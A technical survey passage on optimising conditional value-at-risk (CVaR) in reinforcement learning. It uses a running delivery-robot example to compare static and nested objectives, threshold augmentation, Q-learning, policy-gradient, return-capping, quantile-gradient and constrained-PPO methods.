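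Suppose the delivery robot now has two legs to drive, with no discounting. On the first leg it is on time with probability 0.9 and earns 20, or late with probability 0.1 and earns nothing. Either way it reaches the same junction, where it has the familiar choice: the tarmac for a certain 10, or the gravel ramp for 13 with a 5 per cent risk of -40. There are four plans:

| Plan | Expected return | CVaR at α = 0.1 |
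|---|---|---|
| Always tarmac | 28.00 | 10.00 |
| Ramp only if late | 28.04 | 10.35 |
| Ramp only if on time | 28.32 | -3.50 |
| Always ramp | 28.35 | -4.50 |

A risk-neutral robot takes the ramp whether or not it was late, because the ramp has the higher mean.

The plan with the best CVaR takes the ramp only if the robot is late. Under this plan an on-time trip always returns 30, so the worst tenth of trips are exactly the late ones. CVaR averages over all of them, including the successful crossings, and the ramp has the better average. After an on-time leg, a crash would lower the total to -20 and add a new bad outcome to the tail. The best action at the junction therefore depends on the reward already collected, even though the road ahead is the same.

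Suppose the robot is late and recalculates the CVaR at α = 0.1 for the rest of the trip. The CVaR is now 10 for the tarmac and -13.5 for the ramp, so the robot abandons its original plan and takes the tarmac. This is an example of time inconsistency, in which a plan that was best at the start is no longer best by the same criterion later, even though nothing unexpected has happened. A robot that recalculates this way always ends up on the tarmac, and its CVaR measured from the start is 10 instead of 10.35.

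The objective over several steps can use static or dynamic risk. Static risk applies the risk measure once, to the return of the whole episode, as in the table. Dynamic risk applies it again at every step to what may still happen.

### Carrying a threshold

Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, solved the static problem by adding one number to the state. They minimise costs, but the derivation is the same for returns. It starts from the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula and maximises over policies π as well as over the threshold η:

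max over π of CVaR = max over η of { η - (1/α) × min over π of E[(η - R)⁺] }.

Both searches are maximisations, so their order makes no difference. Once η is fixed, the inner problem is to minimise the expected shortfall below η.

That inner problem splits into steps if the robot keeps track of how much of the threshold remains. After a reward r, the rest of the episode has to supply η - r to avoid a shortfall. With discounting, the remaining threshold y changes according to

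y' = (y - r)/γ,

and the smallest expected shortfall W satisfies a Bellman equation of its own:

W(s, y) = min over a of γ E[W(s', y')],

with W equal to y⁺ at the end of the episode. The pair (s, y) contains everything the policy needs to know about the past.

In the delivery example, suppose the threshold starts at η = 13. If the robot is late, y is still 13. The tarmac then leaves a shortfall of 3 and the ramp an expected shortfall of 2.65, so the ramp is better. If the robot is on time, y falls to -7. The tarmac then leaves no shortfall and the ramp an expected shortfall of 0.05 × 33 = 1.65, so the tarmac is better. The ramp becomes the better choice when the remaining threshold y exceeds about 12.6.

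Finding the best η is harder than it is for a fixed policy, because the best policy changes with η. In the example, the objective rises to 10 at η = 10, stays flat until about 12.6, then climbs to 10.35 at η = 13. A search that starts at 11 and uses only the local slope would stop there and choose the tarmac. Bäuerle and Ott warn that this outer function is generally not convex in their cost version, and that evaluating it at a single point requires solving a whole decision process.

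In a test of the method, a gambler starts with 5 units and plays five games, each with an 80 per cent chance of winning. At α = 0.88, the best policy bets everything every time and ends with 0 or 160 units. At α = 0.025, it never bets. At α = 0.51, the best policy averages 12.31 units over the worst 51 per cent of its outcomes, while betting everything averages zero.

Enlarging the state is an older idea than CVaR, and Wang and Chapman trace it to a 1977 paper on expected utility. The range of the extra variable can often be limited, which partly answers the usual objection that the variable is continuous and unbounded. In *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026), each step costs between 0 and 1, so the total after t steps lies between 0 and t.

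Bäuerle and Ott point out that the original plan is consistent in the sense that a decision maker who fixes the threshold η at the start, and updates it as rewards arrive, never has a reason to change plans, although the risk level implied by the remaining threshold does change.

An engineer may not want this behaviour, because static CVaR lets early rewards offset later damage. If an on-time first leg earned 60 instead of 20, a crash after it would still leave a total of 20, outside the worst tenth. "Always ramp" would then have the same CVaR as "ramp only if late", 10.35, even though it would wreck the robot on an additional 4.5 per cent of trips. If a wrecked robot is unacceptable regardless of earlier rewards, the task needs a larger crash penalty or a separate safety constraint.

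### Applying the risk measure at every step

Ruszczyński (2009), in *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes*, changed the objective so that dynamic programming works without an extra variable. His Markov risk measures replace the expected value in the Bellman equation with a one-step risk measure. For CVaR and rewards, the equation becomes

V(s) = max over a of CVaR[r + γV(s')].

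The value of each state already includes a risk adjustment for everything after it, so the risk measures are nested. The best action depends only on the current state.

*Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (Ruszczyński and Zhang, 2025) calls a dynamic risk measure time-consistent if, whenever two plans have the same cost now and one is at least as good from the next step onward, that plan is also at least as good overall. Any measure with this property must have the nested form, provided it is also monotone, assigns zero risk to zero cost, and counts a known current cost at face value.

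In the delivery example, nested CVaR at α = 0.1 is 10 for the tarmac and -13.5 for the ramp, whatever happened earlier, so maximizing it gives the plan "always tarmac". Maximizing the mean, static CVaR or nested CVaR leads to a different plan in each case.

The nested values are hard to interpret in terms of the whole trip. "Ramp only if late" has a static CVaR of 10.35 and a nested one of -13.5. The lower figure is the average over the worst hundredth of trips, because the calculation takes the worst tenth of the worst tenth. Under static CVaR at α = 0.1, an imaginary adversary can make any trajectory at most ten times as likely. Nested CVaR allows the adversary a factor of ten at every step, which can reach ten billion after ten steps. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, cite this tendency towards excessive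 caution and the difficulty of interpretation as reasons to prefer the static objective.

But nested CVaR is sometimes less cautious than static CVaR. "Ramp only if on time" has a static CVaR of -3.5 and a nested CVaR of 6.5. The nested calculation first replaces the on-time branch with a single value, 20 - 13.5 = 6.5. It then no longer includes the crashes that bring the total down to -20 as separate outcomes, although they make up nearly half of the worst tenth of trips.

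Without discounting, the mean, the worst case and the exponential criterion give the same answer whether they are applied once or step by step. CVaR does so only at its two extremes, where it equals the mean or the worst case.

Learning a nested measure from samples is difficult because one observed next state gives little information about the tail of the possible next states. Ruszczyński and Zhang use a measure that small batches can estimate without bias. They draw N next states from the same state and action, take the worst, and average this result over many batches. With N = 2, the ramp is worth about 7.8, because at least one crash occurs in 9.75 per cent of pairs, so the tarmac is the better choice even with this small batch. Drawing several outcomes from the same state is easy in a simulator but hard with a physical robot that cannot return to exactly the same state.

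Their algorithm estimates the value of each action as a weighted sum of known features. They prove a bound on its regret, the total amount by which its policies fall short of the best one during learning. Over K episodes the bound grows roughly with the square root of K, so the average shortfall per episode shrinks as K grows. The bound also contains the factor N^(H-1), where H is the number of steps, which is 128 for N = 2 and H = 8. This factor comes from the same compounding that makes nested measures cautious, and Ruszczyński and Zhang note that exponential growth with the horizon is unavoidable in general.

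One test assigns eight workers to eight jobs that arrive one at a time. A version of the algorithm that rarely recalculates the best stored actions performed about as well as the full version in roughly half the training time. That comparison used N = 1, the risk-neutral case, so it tests the learning method but not the benefit of caution. Another test applied the method to a short bandit problem with substantial risk.

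### Carrying a risk level

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, kept the static objective but added the risk level to the state instead of a threshold. (The paper also connects CVaR with robustness to modelling errors.) They built on a formula by Pflug and Pichler. For a fixed policy and rewards that arrive only at the end, it reads

CVaR at α = min over ξ of the sum over s' of p(s') ξ(s') × (CVaR at level αξ(s') from s').

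Here p(s') is the probability that the next state is s', and an adversary multiplies it by a factor ξ(s') between 0 and 1/α. The new probabilities must still add up to 1.

For "ramp only if late", the adversary multiplies the probability of being late by ten, which raises it to 1. The risk level on the late branch also rises to 0.1 × 10 = 1, so the formula evaluates the rest of a late trip by its mean and thereby accounts for the switch to the ramp.

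A risk level lies between 0 and 1, so it is easier to put on a grid than an unbounded threshold. Chow and colleagues updated values at a finite set of levels and interpolated between them. They claimed that the exact version of their method finds the optimal policy. Many later methods relied on this claim, including one for motion planning in automated vehicles.

*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample with only one decision. The process starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. State 2 always yields a reward of 10. In state 1 the agent can take a safe action with a reward of 0, or a gamble that yields -50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. The risk level is 0.5.

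With the safe action, the worst half of outcomes are all 0, so CVaR is 0. With the gamble, the worst half consists of -50s with a total probability of 0.2 and 10s with a total probability of 0.3, so CVaR is (0.2 × (-50) + 0.3 × 10)/0.5 = -14. The best possible value is therefore 0, but the dynamic program returns 4.

The dynamic program does two optimisations in the wrong order. The true problem is a max-min, in which the agent commits to a policy and the adversary then chooses the worst weights for it. The dynamic program instead solves a min-max, in which the agent picks its action after seeing the adversary's weights. Let ζ be the adversary's probability for state 1. The safe action is worth 10 - 10ζ overall, and for ζ of 0.4 or more the gamble is worth 90ζ - 50. The agent gambles if the adversary sets ζ near 1 and takes the safe action if the adversary lowers ζ to 0.4, so the adversary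 does best at ζ = 0.6, where both actions are worth 4.

No policy can achieve this, because the agent has to choose one action in state 1. The two actions are tied at ζ = 0.6, so the program could return the gamble, whose true CVaR is -14. A finer grid of risk levels doesn't remove the error, because it is present in the exact equations.

The result does not affect the threshold method, because swapping two maximisations does not change the value. For the same reason, Hau and colleagues could prove that a risk-level decomposition works for VaR, whose formula maximises over the levels. The Pflug-Pichler formula is also still correct for evaluating a policy whose actions do not depend on the adversary's choice.

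Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, examined policies whose actions do depend on the running risk level. They proved that the dynamic program can overestimate such a policy's CVaR but never underestimates it. Its value is exact only if the adversary's choices at individual steps are consistent with a single reweighting of whole trajectories. They also constructed a process in which different starting risk levels require conflicting actions, so no single policy based on the state and running risk level is optimal for all of them. They recommend training a separate policy for each risk level of interest. Policies that carry a threshold avoid this limitation, because one such policy can serve every α with a different starting threshold for each.

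### Q-learning for static CVaR

Q-learning is an off-policy method that learns the value of each action in each state. In principle it can be applied to a state that includes the threshold, but Muni and colleagues identify two problems with Bäuerle and Ott's formulation. All the reward arrives at the end, so the learner gets little guidance before then. The Bellman update also converges to the right answer only within a narrow class of unbounded functions. With an infinite horizon, its only bounded solution is zero everywhere.

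Their solution is to pay the agent at each step for reducing the outstanding shortfall. In terms of the remaining threshold, the new reward is

y⁺ - (y - r)⁺.

If the robot is late at the junction and y = 13, the tarmac earns 13 - 3 = 10, a successful ramp crossing earns 13 and a crash earns -40. If it is on time and y = -7, both the tarmac and a successful crossing earn 0, while a crash earns -33. Over an episode, these rewards add up to η⁺ - (η - R)⁺. For a given η, this sum differs from the original objective only by a constant, so the best policy is the same.

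With this change, each update shrinks errors by at least the discount factor for any bounded starting values. Muni and colleagues also prove that the threshold can be confined to a finite range without loss, which answers much of the old objection to this approach. If the grid points are Δ apart, the error in the optimal CVaR is at most γΔ/((1 - γ)α). Guaranteeing a small error can therefore require a fine grid. At γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, the spacing must be about 0.001 to guarantee an error below 1.

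The Q-learning version converges if it keeps trying every action in every state and its step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. It also uses data efficiently. A single observed step can update the values for every threshold on the grid, because the next threshold can be computed from the current one and the reward.

Muni and colleagues tested a planning version and a learning version on a small grid map where the robot sometimes slipped in the wrong direction. The penalty was 1 for each move and 10 for entering a crater. One run gave policies for every α from 0.01 to 1. As α fell, the robot entered fewer craters and eventually switched to a longer route. The two versions agreed closely except around α = 0.5 to 0.6, where the preferred route changed and the learned results varied more. All the tests used tables of values, not neural networks.

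Kim and Min (2026), in *Predictive CVaR Q-Learning*, address the delayed reward by learning two quantities. One, g, is the probability that the remaining return will be at or below the remaining threshold. The other, f, is the expected remaining return, counting only the cases where that happens. Their recursions are

g = E[g'] and f = E[f' + g'r],

where the primes mark values at the next step. Each reward thus counts in proportion to the chance that the episode ends in the tail. The agent picks the action with the largest f - gy, which is minus the expected shortfall. Kim and Min prove that choosing actions this way never makes the policy's best achievable CVaR worse.

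To keep the agent from becoming too cautious early on, they also vary the starting threshold at random during training. They compared the method with risk-neutral Q-learning in two small tasks at α = 0.1:

| Task | CVaR, risk-neutral | CVaR, learned | CVaR, optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1.96 | 2.45 | 2.50 |
| Grid with obstacles | -58.37 | -55.84 | -53.34 |

The method closed about nine tenths of the gap in the tree but only half of it in the grid, where it had to start from a risk-neutral policy to find a good route. A Q-learning baseline that received all its reward at the end was less stable in both tasks.

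The tree offers a choice between a safe exit and a risky path with a higher mean. Kim and Min write that the optimal policy takes the safe exit when the reward so far is low, but their inequalities must be reversed. After a very low first reward, every possible outcome of the episode falls in the tail, where only the mean matters, so the risky path is better, just as the ramp is better for the late robot.

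Their proofs assume that no exact value of the remaining return has positive probability. The delivery robot violates this assumption, and many robots with fixed bonuses and penalties would too. The decision tree also violates it because its safe exits give fixed rewards, yet the method came close to the optimum there.

Both algorithms give the policy access to the remaining threshold. Muni and colleagues note that most policy-gradient methods for CVaR do not, and search among policies that depend only on the current state. At the delivery robot's junction, such a policy can reach a CVaR of at most 10, even if it chooses randomly between the two roads.

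## On-policy policy gradients for CVaR

Researchers who use policy gradients for CVaR usually accept that limit in exchange for a method that needs no model of the environment and works with any policy whose action probabilities they can differentiate, including large neural networks. The method's main weakness is that it learns from only a small part of its data, and most of the recent work is aimed at fixing this.

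### The gradient of CVaR

An ordinary policy gradient estimates how a small change in the policy's parameters θ would change the expected return. If P is the probability of an episode under the current policy, then

∇E[R] = E[(R - b) × ∇log P],

where b can be any constant. P is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. Only the action probabilities depend on θ, so ∇log P is the sum of ∇log π(a|s) over the steps of the episode, where π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. The learner can compute this sum without knowing how the environment works.

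CVaR is harder because a change in θ also moves the boundary of the tail. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014) showed how to account for this in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*. Let f be the probability density of the return. Then α × CVaR is the integral of z f(z) over all z up to VaR. The derivation has four steps.

1. A change in θ alters f inside the tail and also moves the boundary. The moving boundary adds VaR × f(VaR) × ∇VaR to the gradient of the integral.
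2. The tail always has total probability α, so the same two effects must cancel in the integral of f alone: ∫∇f dz + f(VaR) × ∇VaR = 0.
3. Subtracting VaR times this equation removes the boundary term and leaves α∇CVaR = ∫(z - VaR) ∇f dz.
4. Since ∇f = f × ∇log f, the integral is an average over the tail.

A longer proof extends the result from the density of the return to the probability of the whole episode:

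∇CVaR = E[(R - VaR) × ∇log P | R ≤ VaR].

The constant b could take any value in the ordinary gradient, but in the CVaR gradient it must equal VaR. To estimate the gradient, the algorithm runs N episodes with the current policy, sorts their returns, and takes the one at position αN as the empirical VaR. It multiplies ∇log P for each episode in the tail by R - VaR, sums the results, and divides by αN. It then takes one step along the estimated gradient and discards the batch.

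Suppose the delivery robot has a single leg to drive and takes the ramp with probability p = 0.5 and the tarmac otherwise, with α = 0.1. The policy's only parameter is p, so ∇log P is 1/p = 2 for a ramp trip and -1/(1 - p) = -2 for a tarmac trip. In a typical batch of 1,000 trips, the worst 100 are 25 crashes and 75 tarmac trips, so VaR is 10.

| Outcome | Trips | Shortfall below VaR | Contribution to the gradient |
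|---|---|---|---|
| Crash on the ramp | 25 | 50 | -25 |
| Tarmac | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Successful ramp crossing | 475 | none | 0 |

The estimate of -25 is exact, because CVaR for this policy is 10 - 25p. Tamar and colleagues assume that returns have a continuous distribution. These returns do not, but the formula still works because trips tied at VaR have zero weight, so it doesn't matter how many of them are counted in the tail.

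Applying the ordinary gradient to the worst 100 trips without subtracting VaR gives a biased estimate. In this example the estimate is -35, while the true gradient is -25, so the sign is still right. If every trip also cost a fixed 60 in fuel, the true gradient would stay at -25, but the estimate would become +25 and push the robot towards the ramp. Tamar and colleagues show that this error can be arbitrarily large.

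Their algorithm converges to a local optimum, which even for this robot may not be the global one. If p is 0.97, the worst tenth contains all the crashes, all the tarmac trips and some successful crossings, so VaR is 13. Each tarmac trip now falls 3 short of that threshold, so the update makes the tarmac less likely. The gradient is +3.5, and the robot ends up always taking the ramp, with a CVaR of -13.5 instead of 10. This happens from any starting p above about 0.947.

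The proof also requires batches that grow during training, because the empirical VaR is biased in small samples. With N episodes per batch, the bias in the gradient shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N. If the step size is 1/i at update i, a batch of (log i)⁴ episodes is enough, or about 2,300 episodes at the thousandth update.

Tamar and colleagues tested the method on Tetris with α = 0.05 and N = 1,000. Clearing one to four lines at once scored 1, 4, 8 and 16 points, so a player could take safe single lines or gamble on a large clearance. The CVaR learner and a risk-neutral learner started from the same partly trained policy. The CVaR learner ended with a lower average score and a higher CVaR, and it tended to avoid creating deep wells, which score many points when filled but raise the stack. The policy depended only on the board, not on the score so far.

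### Constraints on CVaR

An engineer may prefer to maximise the mean while keeping CVaR above some limit c. Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2014), in *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs*, combine the two with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which acts as a price on violating the limit. In terms of returns, their Lagrangian is

L = E[R] + λ × (η - E[(η - R)⁺]/α - c).

The bracket is the Rockafellar-Uryasev expression for CVaR minus the limit. The algorithm maximises L over the policy and the threshold η, and minimises it over λ ≥ 0. Each batch of episodes supplies three updates:

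- Threshold: η changes in proportion to λ(1 - F/α), where F is the fraction of returns at or below η. It settles where F equals α, which is at VaR.
- Policy: θ moves along the average of ∇log P × (R - (λ/α)(η - R)⁺). Every episode counts towards the mean, and episodes in the tail carry an extra penalty.
- Multiplier: λ rises while the estimated CVaR is below c and falls while it is above, but never below zero.

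The three step sizes shrink at different rates, so that the threshold moves fastest, then the policy, then the multiplier. Step sizes of n^-0.6, n^-0.8 and n^-1 at update n would satisfy the conditions. After 10,000 updates, the policy's step size would be about 16 per cent of the threshold's, and the multiplier's about 2.5 per cent.

This separation makes the proof possible because Chow and Ghavamzadeh can treat the policy and the multiplier as fixed when analysing the threshold, and the threshold and the policy as already settled when analysing the multiplier. They prove convergence to a local saddle point of L, where the policy is locally optimal for the constrained problem. The result holds only in the limit, and they knew of no result on how fast such algorithms converge. Tamar and colleagues criticise another three-timescale method, by Borkar and Jain, because its slowest step size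 determines how fast it converges, and the same concern seems to apply to this one.

Training the delivery robot under a CVaR constraint can leave it stuck at a policy that violates the constraint. Suppose its CVaR at α = 0.1 must be at least 0. Taking the ramp on 40 per cent of trips meets this limit exactly and has a mean of 10.14. But if λ starts at zero, the policy first moves towards the ramp, which has the higher mean, before λ grows enough to stop it. Once p passes 0.947, the gradient of CVaR also points towards the ramp, so increasing λ only strengthens the push. The robot settles at a CVaR of -13.5, and no increase in λ restores the constraint. Starting with a large λ and a more random policy avoids this.

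*Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs* (Prashanth, 2014) proposes two similar algorithms. One updates after every episode and uses four timescales, because it estimates VaR and CVaR separately. The other uses two timescales and batches that grow over time. The paper outlines convergence proofs but reports no experiments. Its printed pseudocode needs correcting before use, because it has a running average where the gradient formula requires the cost of the individual episode. The average usually lies on the other side of VaR, which would reverse the sign of the update.

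Chow and Ghavamzadeh ran an experiment with a simulated buyer who must either accept the current price or wait while it rises or falls at random. The table shows their costs converted to returns.

| Method | Mean | CVaR | Chance of a loss at or beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, risk-neutral | -0.88 | -2.09 | 5.8% |
| Policy gradient, CVaR constraint | -1.11 | -1.76 | 1.2% |
| Actor-critic, risk-neutral | -1.20 | -2.65 | 2.9% |
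| Actor-critic, CVaR constraint, updated every step | -1.20 | -2.39 | 3.1% |
| Actor-critic, CVaR constraint, partly updated per episode | -1.22 | -2.39 | 2.6% |

The constraint improved CVaR for both the policy gradient and actor-critic learners. But both constrained actor-critics had a worse CVaR than the risk-neutral policy gradient, so the choice of learning algorithm mattered at least as much as the constraint.

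The actor-critics add the remaining threshold to the state, as Bäuerle and Ott's method does, which avoids the limitation of policies that depend only on the current state. In *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) extended both types of algorithm to handle constraints on the probability of a large loss. They also applied the CVaR constraint to a personalised advertising problem, where it kept worst-case revenue above a company's yearly target.

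### Wasted episodes and vanishing gradients

With α = 0.05, a batch of 1,000 episodes leaves 50 in the tail. The fiftieth-worst episode sets the threshold, so it has zero weight. Collecting 1,000 tail episodes requires running 20,000. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) proves that drawing episodes directly from the tail would reduce the variance of the gradient estimate to at most α times its usual value, which is a twentieth in this case.

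The gradient can also vanish completely. Suppose the delivery robot again takes the ramp half the time, but now α is 0.02. A typical batch of 1,000 trips has 25 crashes, so the worst 20 trips are all crashes with a return of -40. VaR is also -40, so every shortfall is zero and the gradient is zero. The 500 tarmac trips all returned 10, but they have no effect on the update. A larger batch would not help, because the true CVaR is -40 for every p from 0.4 to 1.

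Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success". They demonstrate it in a simulated maze where reaching the target earns 16 points and each step loses one, up to a total of 32. The shortest route passes through a zone where a guard is present in 20 per cent of episodes and imposes a random penalty that averages 32 points. The longer route avoids the guard and has the better CVaR. During training with the standard gradient, as many as 90 per cent of episodes reached neither the target nor the guard, and these all had the same low return. At α = 0.05, all returns in the tail were then equal, and the learner could not learn from any episode that happened to find the long route.

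Chance variation between batches rarely gets the learner out of the flat region. Greenberg and colleagues prove that the probability of escaping within a million updates is below one in ten million when α is 0.05, each batch has 400 episodes, and the worst quarter of the policy's episodes all have the same return.

This waste is a serious problem on a physical robot, because on-policy learning needs a fresh batch for every update. With one-minute trips, a batch of 1,000 takes almost 17 hours, and 200 updates take about 139 days of continuous driving. A batch with zero gradient takes just as long but doesn't improve the policy. The useful episodes are also the worst ones, so collecting more of them means more crashes.

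### Softer risk levels and harder conditions

Greenberg and colleagues change both how the learner samples episodes and how many it uses. Their "soft risk" schedule starts with α = 1, so the learner uses every episode, and gradually lowers α to its target. This lets the policy learn to reach the goal before it learns to be cautious.

Meanwhile, a second mechanism, the cross-entropy method, makes difficult conditions more common by repeatedly shifting the sampling distribution towards those that produced the worst returns. In the maze, it can raise the guard's probability from 20 to 80 per cent. To keep the gradient estimate valid, the learner weights episodes with a guard by 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and episodes without one by 0.8/0.2 = 4. Only the sampler has access to the conditions, so the policy must still act without information about whether there is a guard.

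The combined method learned faster than the standard CVaR gradient, with a higher mean and CVaR, on three simulated benchmarks: a maze, following another car, and allocating servers to meet changing demand. In the maze, it found the long route, while the standard method failed. In sample episodes of the car-following task, the risk-neutral policy crashed, the standard CVaR policy kept an unnecessarily long distance, and the new policy kept a moderate one.

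Tamar and colleagues had already used importance sampling, the reweighting behind this sampler, to speed up training in Tetris. With α = 0.01 and batches of 200 games, the tail contained only two games, and their method converged more than twice as fast with importance sampling as without it.

The sampler needs some control over the environment, which is easy to get in a simulator. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that a team training a real car could choose riskier hours or roads, but it could not make a pedestrian step out at a particular moment.

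Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Return Capping* that the soft schedule may also leave the policy stuck at the risk-neutral solution when the cautious one is very different. For example, if the early phase takes the delivery robot's p past 0.947, lowering α to 0.1 afterwards will not bring the robot back to the tarmac.

### Policy mixtures and predicted tails

In 2024, Luo, Pan and colleagues proposed building the policy as a mixture of a risk-neutral policy and an adjustable one. The risk-neutral part can learn from all the data, so the adjustable part has less to learn. According to *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026), this works mainly when the cautious and risk-neutral policies agree in most states. They might agree that often for a car that only needs to drive differently near a junction, but they do not for the delivery robot,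 which has to take another route entirely.

Later tests found small gains at best. Mead and colleagues tried the mixture on Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, with a random extra reward for landing on the right, and it converged to the risk-neutral policy. In Luo and Delage's version of this task, it improved only slightly on the standard CVaR gradient. The mixture sped up learning on a simulated pendulum, but less than the other remedies did.

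Kim and Min's predictive CVaR gradient, also from 2024, came before their Q-learning method. Much like that method, it weights rewards by a network's prediction of the probability that the episode will end in the tail. An episode that ends well can therefore still contribute rewards from the steps at which it was at risk.

The method depends on an accurate predictor. In Luo and Delage's tests, it failed on Lunar Lander and, after some early progress, on a maze. On the pendulum, it earned high returns but did not consistently avoid the region with random rewards. Luo and Delage have a competing method, and their tests used only 20 episodes per update, which leaves little data for training a predictor.

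### Return capping

Mead and colleagues keep every episode but cap its return R at C, then maximise the expected value of min(R, C). They prove that if C equals the VaR of the policy with the best CVaR, any policy that maximises this expected value also has the best CVaR.

The proof splits the capped mean into the contributions from the lowest fraction α of outcomes and from the rest. The lowest fraction contributes at most α times the best possible CVaR, and the rest contributes at most (1 - α)C. The policy with the best CVaR reaches both limits, so any other policy that maximises the capped mean must reach them too. The method is closely related to the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula, because the mean of min(R, C) equals C - E[(C - R)⁺]. Capping therefore fixes the formula's threshold η at C and leaves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

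For the delivery robot, the right cap is 10. With this cap, the tarmac still earns 10, while the ramp averages 0.95 × 10 - 0.05 × 40 = 7.5. The gradient is therefore -2.5 for every p, which removes both the flat region and the local optimum.

Like Muni and colleagues' Q-learning method, the algorithm can divide this return into rewards for each step. If the return is capped at 10 and a robot that has already collected 8 earns another 5, it receives 2 for that step.

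Nobody knows the right cap in advance, so Mead and colleagues move it gradually towards the current policy's VaR but never let it fall below a chosen minimum. This can bring back the local optimum. If the delivery robot always takes the ramp, its VaR at α = 0.1 is 13. With the cap at 13, the ramp is worth 10.35 against 10 for the tarmac, so the robot keeps taking the ramp.

Mead and colleagues compared capping with the standard CVaR gradient and with a stronger baseline that applies proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to the worst fraction α of episodes. PPO is a widely used on-policy algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy, which lets it make several passes over a batch before discarding it. The results below are from six training runs per method in a version of Greenberg and colleagues' maze with α = 0.05.

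| Method | Took the cautious route | Took the short route past the guard | Never reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return capping | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO on the worst 5% | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Standard CVaR gradient | 0 | 0 | 6 |

In a simpler grid maze, PPO on the tail also found the cautious route every time but needed about twice as many steps. On a simulated road network the two methods performed similarly, except that two of the eight PPO runs failed. Mead and colleagues show those two in an appendix, not in the main plot. In a betting game with an 80 per cent chance of winning each bet, the standard CVaR gradient converged to betting almost nothing, and neither baseline matched return capping.

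The results depended heavily on the minimum cap. In both mazes, the theoretically correct value gave the worst results because the learner settled on the short route before discovering the long one, and a much lower minimum worked better. Lunar Lander needed a higher minimum, which Mead and colleagues took from the CVaR of a trained risk-neutral policy. Training that policy took another 400,000 steps. The theorem identifies the best policy under the correct cap, but a learner may reach that policy more easily by starting with a different cap.

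### Quantile gradients

Luo and Delage use the fact that CVaR is the average of VaR over all levels from 0 to α. Hau and colleagues proved that VaR has a valid step-by-step decomposition, so a learner can improve it using data from every episode. Luo and Delage add a gradient for these VaRs to the standard CVaR gradient. Both gradients have the same objective, so they can be weighted in any way without changing it.

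Their critic predicts the quantiles of the remaining return in each state. At the start of an episode, the algorithm picks a level at random between 0 and α. After each reward, it works out which quantile of the remaining return would still lead to the same total. This quantile works much like the remaining threshold in Bäuerle and Ott's method, but the algorithm uses it only for training, and the final policy needs only the current state.

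In the simplest version, at level 0.1, an action scores +0.1 if the outcome reaches the predicted quantile and -0.9 if it falls below. The average score is zero when exactly a tenth of outcomes fall below the quantile. If fewer of an action's outcomes fall below it, the action has a positive average score and becomes more likely. Successful episodes therefore contribute to every update, even when the tail is flat.

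Luo and Delage leave open whether the quantile updates converge to the best policy from an arbitrary start. As a safeguard, they reduce the weight on the quantile part to zero over time, after which the guarantees of the standard CVaR gradient apply.

The experiments used ten simulated training runs per method on each of three tasks. In a maze with α = 0.1, the new method quickly settled on the cautious route, while return capping earned high returns but did not find that route in every run. On Lunar Lander with α = 0.2, only the new method landed on the safe side almost every time, and it had the highest CVaR. On the pendulum, it earned high returns while staying out of the noisy region, which return capping did not do consistently.

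The comparison puts the standard gradient at a disadvantage, because at α = 0.1 a batch of 20 episodes has only two in the tail, and one of those sets the threshold. Luo and Delage also removed PPO's limit on update size from all the methods, which may partly explain why their results for return capping differ from those of Mead and colleagues.

The tasks are fairly easy. On Lunar Lander and the pendulum, the risky region adds random reward with a mean of zero, so avoiding it need not lower the expected return. Mead and colleagues had objected to this design and added 70 points for landing on the risky side, so that the learner must give up some average return for safety. Testing quantile gradients on that version would be more informative.

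### Risk constraints around standard PPO

In *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025) handle a risk constraint by changing the reward, so they can train with an unmodified algorithm such as PPO. Other researchers build a CVaR constraint into PPO itself, as in CPPO and a controller for a four-legged robot.

Suppose the constraint limits the CVaR of a robot's speed v to c. With a speed threshold u and a multiplier λ, PPO receives the usual reward r at each step plus

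λ × (c - u - (v - u)⁺/α).

For fixed u and λ, this penalizes every step on which the robot goes faster than u. An outer loop alternates between using PPO to find a good policy and adjusting u and λ with data from that policy. The same approach works for several constraints at once and for other risk measures with a similar formula.

However, Lee and colleagues apply CVaR to individual time steps rather than to the episode's return. Suppose one policy has a single collision in each of 100 equally long episodes, and another has 100 collisions in one episode and none in the other 99. Without discounting, both policies have the same distribution of costs per step, and so the same CVaR in this framework. But the worst episode has one collision under the first policy and 100 under the second. The method is therefore better suited to limits on speed or force, which matter at every moment, than to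 limits on the total damage in one trip.

In return, the method has stronger theoretical guarantees than the earlier Lagrangian methods. If some policy strictly satisfies the constraints for every threshold in a region around the best one, solving the Lagrangian problem over that region also solves the original problem. The outer loop approaches a stationary point if PPO's policies are close enough to optimal and the problem is smooth. With noisy gradients, the bound on the number of iterations grows like 1/ε⁸, where ε is the desired accuracy, and each iteration includes a run of PPO.

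On simulated navigation tasks, where a violation costs one point per step, the constrained agents had no violations in their last ten evaluation episodes.

| Task | Violation cost, PPO | Violation cost, constrained | Reward, PPO | Reward, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.76 | 0 | 24.29 | 2.58 |
| Circle | 206.74 | 0 | 60.18 | 39.19 |
| Goal | 45.09 | 0 | 21.89 | 13.56 |
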